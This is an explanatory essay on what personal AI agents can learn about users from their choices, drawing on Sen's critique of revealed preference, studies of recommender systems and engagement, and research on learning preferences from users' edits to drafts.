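Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, began publishing objections to revealed preference in 1973. His 1977 essay *Rational Fools* depends on a distinction between acting from self-interest, from sympathy and from commitment, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) summarizes. Sympathy means that other people's welfare affects your own, while commitment can lead you to act even when it doesn't. In the passage quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), someone who feels sick at the thought of others being tortured has sympathy, while someone who feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it has a commitment.

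How much of a problem this is depends on what "preference" means. If it means a ranking of options with all things considered, a person who keeps a commitment does prefer keeping it, and their choice reveals that preference. But the choice doesn't reveal that they enjoy it or would like more of it. A user who answers every email from a difficult relative within the hour may be doing what they think best without enjoying the contact. If an agent then suggested a weekly call, it would be mistaking the user's sense of duty for affection.

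Manners cause a different problem. Dietrich and List describe someone who politely never takes the largest piece of cake, but takes the second largest. Offered a medium slice and a small one, this person takes the small one. When a large slice is added, they take the medium one. The small and medium slices were available both times, so the person has broken the weak axiom while following a sensible rule. Similarly, a user scheduling a meeting might choose 30 minutes when a client offers 30 or 60, but 60 when the client offers 30, 60 or 90, so as not to seem grudging.

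An extra option can also carry information. A diner might order chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frogs' legs, because a kitchen that serves frogs' legs can probably cook a steak.

Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In the cake example, the person's behavior looks consistent to an observer who knows about the rule of politeness, but otherwise looks like a change of mind.

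An obvious way to remove the contradiction is to describe the options in more detail, so that "the medium slice when it is the largest" and "the medium slice when there is a larger one" count as different options. But it is hard to know how much detail to include. Schwarz considers someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana. They might want to leave the banana for somebody else, or like taking whatever is on the left, or care that it is a Monday afternoon in Paris. If the observer allows for every such possibility, the same option never comes up twice and past choices can't predict anything. Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care only about which goods they get. Schwarz objects that people care about more than that, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent their values.

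### Consistent choices that miss what a person wants

Even perfectly consistent choices can be misleading. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who receives two job candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that A was the better candidate, but the person never read the files and just likes whichever is on top. Someone who always picks what they like least also satisfies the weak axiom, as in the reversed account of the newsletter reader.

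A person with weakness of will does one thing while judging that another would be better. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, for example, a simulated diner set out for the vegetarian café and ended up eating donuts. Much media use involves the same conflict. Habit, by contrast, may involve no judgment to go against. A user who has swiped away a daily alert for six years probably decided about it once, if ever, so the two thousand swipes since then add very little evidence of what the user prefers.

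People can also be wrong about their own tastes. *Preference Discovery* gives the example of one of its authors, who had avoided celeriac until recently because she expected to dislike it, and then found that she liked it. Her earlier avoidance revealed a false belief about her taste.

*Adaptive preferences* are harder to deal with. Following Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to what they can get. Elster used Aesop's fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that adaptive preferences make satisfaction a poor measure of how well deprived people are doing, since people who expect little may be satisfied even when they are badly off.

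Suppose a manager turned down a user's requests to work from home on Fridays until the user stopped asking. The user may still want Fridays at home but see no point in asking. Their silence then reflects their options rather than their preferences, and they would say so if someone asked. Or they may have come to think that working from home is overrated, in which case neither their actions nor their sincere answers would show the earlier wish. It isn't obvious that an agent should look for that wish. People also adapt in healthy ways, and someone who lost interest in opera after moving to a small town doesn't need help getting it back. But an agent shouldn't treat the adapted preference as fixed either. If a new manager allows remote Fridays, the agent could reasonably mention it.

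The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge what is good for people from their choices while excluding choices made in error. Roughly, they rank $x$ above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, after removing choices the person made while misunderstanding or overlooking their options. The rule gives no ranking for nine deletions and one opening, because the user has chosen each option when the other was available. An analyst who discards the opening as a slip of the thumb would conclude that the user prefers deleting, while one who discards the nine deletions as hasty would conclude the opposite. Deciding which choices were errors takes evidence about the user's attention and beliefs, which the choices alone don't supply.

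Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, tries to recover people's biases from their choices, then filters out those biases before estimating what people value. But Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that any such method has to assume something about what a bias looks like.

### The case for revealed preference

Philosophers who still defend revealed preference are aware of these problems. Clarke argues in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* that economists can treat preferences as shorthand for choices without accepting the more dubious doctrines that have often accompanied the idea.

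The theory's main attraction is that it requires the observer to assume very little about what causes a choice. Thoma (2021) observes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people choose from habit, on impulse, after long thought or out of obligation, and that psychologists still disagree about how they make decisions. Because the theory leaves the causes open, it applies to all of these choices, and even to those of rats and pigeons.

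Thoma also thinks the alternative credits people with thoughts they don't have. In one of Thoma's examples, someone drinks coffee one day because they like the taste, and tea the next to keep calm before an important meeting. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank options like "coffee on a day with no important meeting". The drinker probably never formed an attitude that detailed, since meetings didn't cross their mind on the first day. Likewise, a user who deletes a newsletter in two seconds is unlikely to have a considered view about newsletters with dull subject lines on busy mornings, and an agent that records such a view is making it up.

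*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts a "limited mentalism" to deal with cases like Sam's. The observer has to describe the options in a way that fits the person's beliefs, but can still treat the preference as a choice between the options described that way. Sam chose what she took to be avocado. Beck reports that the description must also include any feature the person notices that would change their choice. This condition covers the important meeting and would also cover the larger slice of cake.

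Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objection about explanation by rejecting the theory of explanation it relies on. The unificationist alternative holds, roughly, that a good explanation brings many facts under a few patterns and needn't name a cause. The later article, *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that a tendency to behave in a certain way can be a cause after all.

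Vredenburgh's example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two groups, dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal moves when the share of its neighbors that are its own kind falls below a threshold. If the groups are about equal in size and every animal has the same threshold, the grid stays mixed when the threshold is below one third and becomes segregated when it is above. The result doesn't depend on why the animals move. Some might dislike the other group, while others might enjoy being in a minority as long as it isn't too small. Vredenburgh therefore argues that the tendency to move explains the pattern better than the various motives would.

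Finally, defenders can point out that asking people doesn't work well either. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* describes someone who talks at length about composers and concertos but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. People say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger. Such claims are *stated preferences*, and economists tend to trust them less than people's choices because people risk little by saying something untrue and like to make a good impression.

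What people say can be informative even when their choices seem to contradict it. Playing more than two hours of Taylor Swift a day is strong evidence of what a listener will play tomorrow, but weaker evidence that they lied about preferring concertos. They may play pop while cooking and save concertos for evenings when they can concentrate, or wish they had more such evenings. Statements can also cover things that no record contains, such as options the person has never had and the reasons for a choice. And instructions to an agent have direct consequences that survey answers lack. A user who writes "cancel the newsletter" will lose the newsletter, so they have a reason to mean it.

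### Where the defense falls short

Beck accepts the method as long as economists supplement it with other evidence, but objects to the definition and, as a result, to the rule about evidence.

Beck objects to limited mentalism by asking why the observer should describe options using only the features that would change a person's choice. The natural answer is that the person cares about those features. But then the observer has to know what the person cares about in order to describe the options, so Thoma's account still relies on preferences. Schwarz also doubts the rule on beliefs. Suppose someone knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but mixes them up. "Taking the water" and "taking the petrol" seem to fit their beliefs about their options, yet if they take the petrol by mistake, nobody should conclude that they prefer it.

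Beck also denies that behaviorism is the only way to leave open what causes people's choices. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever mechanism does it, so they can talk about preferences without settling the psychology. This view has a practical advantage. Suppose an observer sees the coffee drinker only on days without important meetings, and concludes that they always prefer coffee. The conclusion fits every observed choice, but it is false as a claim about what produces the choices, because it leaves out the effect of a meeting. An agent that treats its conclusion as a claim about what produces the choices has a reason to hesitate before ordering coffee on the morning of a job interview.

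Hausman's view suggests why defenders gain little by appealing to what people would choose instead of what they have chosen. To predict what a user would choose from a menu they have never seen, an observer has to assume that the user would tend to pick a particular option if they believed it was available. A tendency that depends on belief looks a lot like a preference in the mental sense. For example, the names on the ballot change between elections, so someone's past votes help predict their next one only because they are evidence of which policies and people that person favors.

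On causes, Beck argues that changing a preference that is nothing but a choice would have to mean changing what someone's hand does without changing whatever led to the movement. In the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, a lemonade vendor keeps reaching for his hat and ending up with another one. Making him pick up the wrong hat today wouldn't make him want it tomorrow. This argument works well against treating single choices as causes, but less well against Vredenburgh, who appeals to tendencies that last from one choice to the next.

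But Vredenburgh also allows that a psychological explanation is often better when the question is why one person chose a particular option, and that knowing someone's reasons helps to explain their choices among new options. Schelling's model explains what happens to a whole neighborhood. Similarly, a mail provider forecasting how many newsletters its customers will delete next month can ignore their motives. A personal agent, however, has one user and has to deal with messages that user has never seen.

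Vredenburgh adds that behavioral explanations do well when people's surroundings leave them little room to choose. Such surroundings make it hard for an agent to learn what its user wants. If nobody in the office can refuse the boss's invitations, the user's record of accepting them is excellent for predicting whether the user will accept the next one but almost worthless as evidence that the user wants to go.

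Hédoin (2016) argues in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’* that modern versions of the theory partly escape Sen's objections because they no longer assume that motives don't exist, but that the objections still apply outside consumer choice and markets. One remaining problem is that people's preferences can be incomplete. For example, a user may have no view on whether a reunion is worth attending, but will still accept, decline or ignore the invitation. An agent that assumes this choice reveals a ranking will infer a preference the user doesn't have.

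### Reading a deletion or a reply

These arguments suggest several things besides the obvious preference that may explain a user's action. An agent can sometimes use other evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

| What is behind the deletion | What an agent might wrongly conclude | What would help to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The user mistook a real invoice for a scam | They don't want to deal with this supplier | They pay after the supplier phones |
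| The mail program offers only "keep" and "delete" | They never want to see the message again | They start archiving once there is a button for it |
| They expect nobody else to come to the reunion | They dislike reunions | They ask who is going, or write that it's a shame |
| They delete every automated alert by reflex | They have considered this alert and rejected it | They complain about missing one |
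| They gave up on internal job openings after two rejections | They are happy where they are | Perhaps nothing, until someone invites them to apply |

Sen's objections apply more to replies than to deletions, because a reply has an audience. Deleting a newsletter hurts nobody, so manners and duty rarely affect that choice. When a user writes "happy to help" to a neighbor who wants a lift to the airport, sending the reply is a choice and the words are a stated preference, but the user chose the words for the neighbor's benefit. The agent can reasonably conclude that the user has agreed to drive, but it has learned much less about whether they like driving people to airports.

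Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy people's preferences at all. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They also point out that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. In their view, an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as the role of an assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good human assistant, for example, wouldn't throw away an unopened letter from the tax office, even if the employer had often done so.

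A defender of preferences could reply that the employer, all things considered, would rather not be fined, so the assistant is still following a preference and has only refused to infer it from what the employer throws away. The defender could also ask how people would negotiate standards without saying what they want. These replies give some reason not to drop preferences altogether. They are weaker against the claim that an agent also needs standards, because no ranking of the user's options determines what the agent owes to the people who write to the user. The agent would still have to learn from the user details that standards for the role don't cover, such as whether this user signs off with "Thanks" or just a first name.

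## What have recommender systems shown about learning from behavior?

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products people see, have inferred preferences from behavior for much longer than personal agents have. Researchers have compared those inferences with what users say they want. Behavior predicts what people will do next very well, but it is a poorer guide to what they are glad to have seen. How much poorer depends on the kind of action and on how the choice came about.

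### From star ratings to viewing records

Early research on recommenders mostly used ratings, which are easy to interpret because someone who gives a film one star is saying they disliked it. But many people don't rate things, and some services have no way to ask. Recommenders can instead use clicks, views, purchases and skips, which the field calls *implicit feedback*. Volkovs and Yu, in *Effective Latent Models for Binary Feedback in Recommender Systems*, note that a service can often collect this feedback more cheaply and in much larger quantities than ratings.

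Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for a digital television service that couldn't ask its viewers what they liked. They had four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programs. In more than 99% of the roughly five billion household-program pairs, the household hadn't watched the program.

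Those blanks are hard to interpret. A viewer who didn't watch a program may dislike it, but may also have been out, watching something else at that hour, or unaware of it. If the algorithm ignored the blanks, it would learn only from programs people had chosen to watch, which would badly distort its estimates of their tastes. Counting each blank as a dislike would make it look as if everyone hates nearly everything.

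Hu and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each observation into a guess about preference and a degree of confidence in that guess. Let $r_{ui}$ be the number of times user $u$ watched program $i$, with 0.7 meaning 70% of one showing. Then

$$p_{ui} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{ui} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_{ui} = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\, r_{ui}$$

The preference $p_{ui}$ is either yes or no. The confidence $c_{ui}$ starts at 1 and grows as the user watches more of a program. With $\alpha = 40$, a value that worked well, the confidence is 1 for a program the user never watched, 41 for one they watched once, and 81 for one they watched twice.

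The algorithm then describes each user and each program with a short list of numbers, $x_u$ and $y_i$, and chooses them to minimize

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i)^2 \;+\; \text{a penalty on large values}$$

The penalty for predicting "no" for a program the user watched all the way through is therefore at least 41 times the penalty for predicting "yes" for one they didn't watch. Because each unwatched program counts for so little, the algorithm can still predict that the user would like one if viewers with similar habits watch it.

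Heavier use raises confidence that a user likes something, but doesn't imply that they like it more. Someone may watch their favorite film once and a tolerable series every week. Viewing time can also overstate interest because people fall asleep with the television on, so Hu and colleagues halved the weight of the third program in a row on one channel and gave the fifth almost none.

They tested the system by ranking programs for each user and checking which ones the user watched the following week, leaving out anything the user had watched in the previous month. Random ranking would put the watched programs halfway down the list on average. Ranking by popularity put them 16.5% of the way down, and the full model put them 8.4% of the way down. In versions of equal size, dropping the confidence weights worsened the result from 8.6% to 10.5%, and predicting the raw amount of viewing worsened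 it to 13.4%.

Under this rule, the user who opens five newsletters a year has a preference of "yes", held with moderate confidence. The deletions wouldn't count, because the formula records only consumption. Treating nine deletions as nine rejections would overstate the user's dislike, but ignoring them discards evidence. A viewer may never have heard of a program they didn't watch, whereas someone who deletes a message has usually at least seen that it arrived.

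More data helped less than one might expect. The model did about equally well for light and heavy viewers, apart from people with almost no viewing history. Hu and colleagues suspected that many of the heaviest "viewers" were several people sharing one television. An agent could also mistake several people for one user when a couple or an office shares a mailbox.

The test also rewards predicting what people will watch, while a recommender is supposed to find things they wouldn't have found on their own. Hu and colleagues saw no way to measure that without studying and surveying users. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes this mismatch as a general fault in machine learning about people, in which an algorithm predicts clicks while its designers hope to identify preferences.

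### Clicks depend on what people saw

People are more likely to click things near the top of a list, which is called *position bias*. They also can't click what a system never showed them, which causes *exposure bias*. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked people's eyes as they searched the web and compared their clicks with separate judgments of how relevant the results were. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased, so it is hard to tell from a click alone how relevant a result is. Comparisons between results, inferred from clicks, were reasonably accurate on average. For example, someone reading from the top who skips the second result and clicks the third probably thought the third looked better than the second, but may never have looked at the sixth. Joachims (2007) found that such comparisons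 also hold up between the results of successive searches, when people rephrase their query.

An observer who knows how often people look at each position in a list can correct for the differences with *inverse propensity weighting*, which divides each click by the probability that the person saw the item. Suppose 1,000 people get the same list, and 90% look at the first item while 20% look at the sixth.

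| Position | Clicks | Chance that a person looks | Clicks divided by that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Sixth | 40 | 0.2 | 200 |

The first item got more than twice as many clicks, but the sixth appealed to twice as large a share of the people who saw it. If everyone had looked at both, the sixth would have gotten 200 clicks and the first 100.

The correction is accurate only if the probabilities are. If 40% of people actually look at the sixth item, its corrected total is 100 and the two items are tied. A platform can estimate the probabilities by shuffling some lists and measuring how clicks change. Small probabilities cause problems even when they are accurate, because a single accidental click on an item that 1% of people see counts as 100 clicks. The correction can't help with items nobody saw, because they have no clicks to adjust.

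A mail program creates the same biases when it puts some messages in a "low priority" tab. If the user checks that tab once a week, the messages in it will go unread longer, regardless of what they contain. An agent with one user and a few dozen messages has too little data to estimate precise weights, but it can at least avoid counting a message as ignored when the user never scrolled down to it.

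### Why more engagement can mean less value

By correcting for position, a platform can learn what people would click if they saw everything, but they may still click things they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

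Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and count only the value the reflective self gets from a visit. The user views items one at a time. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average and takes up time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, it stays interested with probability $q$. Once it loses interest, it wants to leave, but each item has a probability $p$ of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without making a decision. They call $p$ the *moreishness* of the content.

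A visit therefore has a worthwhile part followed by an overrun. The worthwhile part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v - W$. The overrun lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$. For a user who visits,

$$\text{expected value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected value is negative. Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

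| Moreishness $p$ | Average length in items | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only visit length would see constant improvement until the user suddenly left. Visits are longest at exactly the point where the user gets nothing from them, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general when only moreishness changes. The platform could also have reached an average of 14 items by holding the reflective self's interest for longer. Those visits would have been worth 7 to the user instead of 1, but visit length alone would not distinguish the two cases.

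Content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that $\bar v$ rises by 0.4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. The value to the user then rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when $p$ is about 0.9. So a platform that starts with dull content can be right at first that longer visits mean happier users, but become wrong as its content grows more moreish, even if its method stays the same.

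The platform in the model fails even though it aims only to make its users happy, because it assumes that their behavior shows what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in working only for the user would have the same problem if it reordered posts by what the user engages with. A personal agent that works only for its user could fail in the same way.

The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what the person wants, but behavior can't show whether that is true. Someone who stays up late watching comedy clips may regret it the next morning and still, on balance, be glad of such evenings. The model also treats opening an app as a considered decision, which would make return visits much better evidence of what people want than long visits, but many people open apps by reflex.

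### Comparing feeds with what users say they want

In February 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users that month and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

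The algorithm did slightly better than the latest tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but worse for political tweets, by 0.18. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So behavior was somewhat useful as a guide to what people wanted, but it was misleading about politics, where it is easy to provoke a reaction.

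Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's answers. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, mostly because people had asked for fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward their opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can produce a feed that favors their own side. The new feeds could draw only on those tweets, though, and participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

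*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, a study from August 2026, helps to explain which behavior misleads. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed. The users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in those posts, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm promoted. The users had chosen whom to follow fairly well, but the algorithm then promoted the posts that suited them less.

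Likes and reposts matched users' values quite well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. Replies were almost unrelated to those values, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that replies cause the mismatch between users' values and what X promotes, and their data on individual engagement came from 149 people. A replication found the same gap between the parties, though the relationship between Republicans' values and what X promoted was slightly positive.

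### Quick choices and careful ones

One explanation for these gaps is that people scroll without thinking. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by looking at a bias most people wouldn't endorse, favoring their own group. They asked 981 people to pick four movies from strangers' recommendations, and randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested a race and gender. They also varied the time pressure. Some participants had five minutes and a clock showing milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty.

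People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the person recommending it seemed to belong to their own group, and people in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained a ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one position higher.

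A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. The bias in their choices was small and statistically insignificant, and if anything it was larger without time pressure. Yet algorithms trained on hurried choices still showed more bias than those trained on unhurried ones (3.3 ranking positions versus 1.9). An algorithm that averages over many choices can turn a preference too weak to detect in people into a visible pattern in a ranking.

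Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook, where 662 American users rated how much they wanted to see the posts in their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the feed ranked those by friends of their own race 1.2 positions higher. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people say they consider more carefully, showed no detectable bias. The pattern was similar among 200 users in India, with religion in place of race. But the feed and the friend suggestions differ in other ways, and for friend suggestions the researchers asked how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted to add them, so the results are at best suggestive about the role of haste in the bias.

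The effect can also build up. In a subgroup of 104 Americans, friends of the user's own race wrote 45% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten Facebook displayed, and 60% of the last ten the user had reacted to or commented on. Someone who saw only the reactions and comments would considerably overestimate how much users preferred posts by friends of their own race.

An action that takes more effort can still be a poor sign of what a person values. Agan and colleagues class commenting as one of the less automatic things people do online, yet on X, replies were the least reliable sign of people's values. A person can put a lot of thought into a furious reply. Their purpose matters as well as how long they thought, and a count of replies doesn't record that purpose.

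### Buttons for saying no

YouTube lets people reject recommendations directly. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested how well that works with 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos for five of six randomly assigned groups. In four of those groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal, which differed by group, and in the fifth it did nothing. Research assistants reviewed 44,434 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation, judging whether the later video was too similar. A model trained on their judgments classified the rest of the 163 million pairs.

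Engadget reported how many unwanted recommendations each signal prevented.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* calls the overall effect meager. The measure may understate the effect, since Mozilla counted any similar video as unwanted. Someone who rejects one cooking video may be happy to see another, and may go on watching cooking videos. Mozilla acknowledges both problems. Even so, removing a video from the watch history was more than twice as effective as clicking "not interested".

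The most effective signal, "don't recommend channel", was also the most specific. It applies to one channel, whereas "not interested" could refer to the video, its subject or the person presenting it. YouTube could follow a "don't recommend channel" request perfectly and still do badly on Mozilla's test by recommending similar videos from other channels.

### Why platforms still rely on behavior

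The main reason for platforms to keep using behavior is that few people answer questions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video. The system asks on about 0.5% of views. Although answering takes a single tap, viewers click on fewer than 2% of those questions, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

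*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) describes a similar problem with a news service that emails its recommendations. Many readers skim the headlines and never click, like the user who gets enough from a newsletter's preview, so their behavior doesn't show whether they are satisfied. The team sent weekly surveys to find out, but very few readers filled them in.

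The people who do answer may also be unusual. If annoyed viewers respond three times as often as contented ones, a platform has to count each contented answer three times to get the balance right. This is called inverse propensity weighting, and Li and colleagues mention earlier work that applies it to surveys. Simple questions also let people ask for more of everything. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a 2026 study of young adults, avoids this by having participants divide a fixed number of coins among kinds of posts, so that asking for more of one means accepting less of another.

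Platforms increasingly combine behavior with survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in their rankings and that doing so can make users more likely to stay. Behavior still dominates those rankings. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues gave survey answers a separate part of the model so that the far more numerous clicks and viewing times wouldn't outweigh them, and satisfaction improved in live tests. Agan and colleagues suggest using a small survey to find the kinds of content where behavior differs from stated wishes, then adjusting the rankings of all such content.

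The best recent evidence on what asking users adds comes from MovieLens, a site where people rate movies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from prompts that asked members how they expected to rate movies they hadn't seen. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts. In 551 cases, a member made a guess and then rated the movie at least a day later.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of movies in the right order |
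|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 72% |
| Recommenders the researchers trained | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 56% |

Adding members' own guesses about how much they would enjoy a film to everything the algorithms knew cut the squared error of the predictions by 26%. Psychologists might have expected these guesses to do worse, since people often misjudge how much they will enjoy things. But a member may know that the trailer didn't interest them, or that a friend with similar taste loved the film, and neither fact appears in any rating.

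For ordering one person's movies, however, the difference between the members and the trained recommenders wasn't statistically significant, and on old movies with many ratings the algorithms did as well or better. The sample is also selective, because only about 2% of the guesses led to a usable rating and people tend to watch what they expect to like. Members might also have adjusted their ratings to fit their guesses. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at movies that members had rated years earlier and later reported as unseen. Guesses about those movies still correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings.

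### From recommendations to actions

A personal agent can adopt several of these lessons directly. It should record what it thinks the user wants separately from how sure it is, so that one opened message doesn't count as much as twenty. It should also account for what the user never saw and for replies sent out of irritation.

An email agent can't rely on a recommender's main strength, data from other people, because it mostly has one user's mail. When one viewer's record is thin, Hu and colleagues' algorithm fills the gaps with data from 300,000 households, and a platform can shuffle lists for a few thousand users to measure how position affects clicks. The agent's language model has learned a good deal about what people generally do with newsletters, but that helps least where this user is unusual.

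An agent can ask the user directly and choose when to do so. The MovieLens prompts appeared on a homepage where nothing depended on the answer. A question like "You've opened five of the last fifty issues. Shall I unsubscribe?" concerns something that is about to happen, so the user has more reason to reply. Chen and colleagues found that members' earlier guesses about other movies couldn't replace a guess about the movie in question, which suggests asking about the particular newsletter rather than newsletters in general. But every question interrupts the user, and an agent that asks fifty a day will soon get a response rate as low as MovieLens's. It should ask only when its evidence is weak and a mistake would matter.

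Mistakes matter more for an agent than for a recommender system because the agent acts on them. In Hu and colleagues' test, the top 1% of a user's recommendations, about 170 programs, included 27% of the new programs that the user went on to watch. That is impressive for a list, because the user can easily skip the rest. Suppose an agent predicted that its user would want to decline ten meetings, and was right about one. Reading these as suggestions would waste a few seconds of the user's time, but if the agent declined all ten, the user would have to apologize to colleagues for nine mistakes.

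## What can an agent learn from a user's edits to its work?

When a user rewrites an agent's draft before sending it, the edit shows which words the user rejected, what they wanted instead, and roughly how much effort they put in. A click is less detailed evidence, since it shows a recommender which item someone chose but not what was wrong with the others. Users also have a reason to edit drafts carefully, because the text goes out in their name. But an edit doesn't show why the user made it, and the agent has to guess the reason to know which later drafts to write differently.

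### From an edit to a written guess

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which an agent learns a written description of the user's taste. In round $t$, the user supplies a context $x_t$, such as notes for an email. The agent guesses a preference $f_t$, for example "informal, short, no closing", and writes a draft $y_t$ to suit it. The user turns the draft into $y'_t$, guided by a real preference $f^*_t$ that the agent never sees. The agent then incurs a cost

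$$c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one text into the other. The count is in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Counting whole words, changing "Best regards" to "Thanks" costs two, for one replacement and one deletion. The agent tries to keep the total cost over all rounds as low as possible.

Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

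1. It converts the new context into a list of numbers and finds the $k$ most similar contexts from earlier rounds.
2. A language model merges the preferences stored with those contexts into one description.
3. The agent writes a draft that follows the description, and the user edits it.
4. If the edit is large, the language model writes down a preference that would explain it. If the edit is tiny or absent, the agent keeps the description it has just used.
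5. The agent stores the result with the new context.

The language model itself never changes. Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning (further training) a separate model for every user, which would be expensive and could invalidate the original model's safety testing. Users can also read the written preferences and correct any that are wrong.

### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

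Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and on writing emails from notes, for 200 rounds each. The documents came from five sources in the first task and four in the second, and each source had its own preference. Emails to friends about personal problems, for example, were supposed to be informal and have no closing, while milestone reports to superiors needed a professional greeting and closing. The agent had to infer the kind of document from its text. GPT-4 played the user. It checked whether each draft satisfied the preference and rewrote only those that didn't.

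| Method | Total edits to summaries | Total edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, inferred from an initial trial period | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits shown to the model | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, with the model also stating a preference | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, merging five stored preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
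| Agent told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

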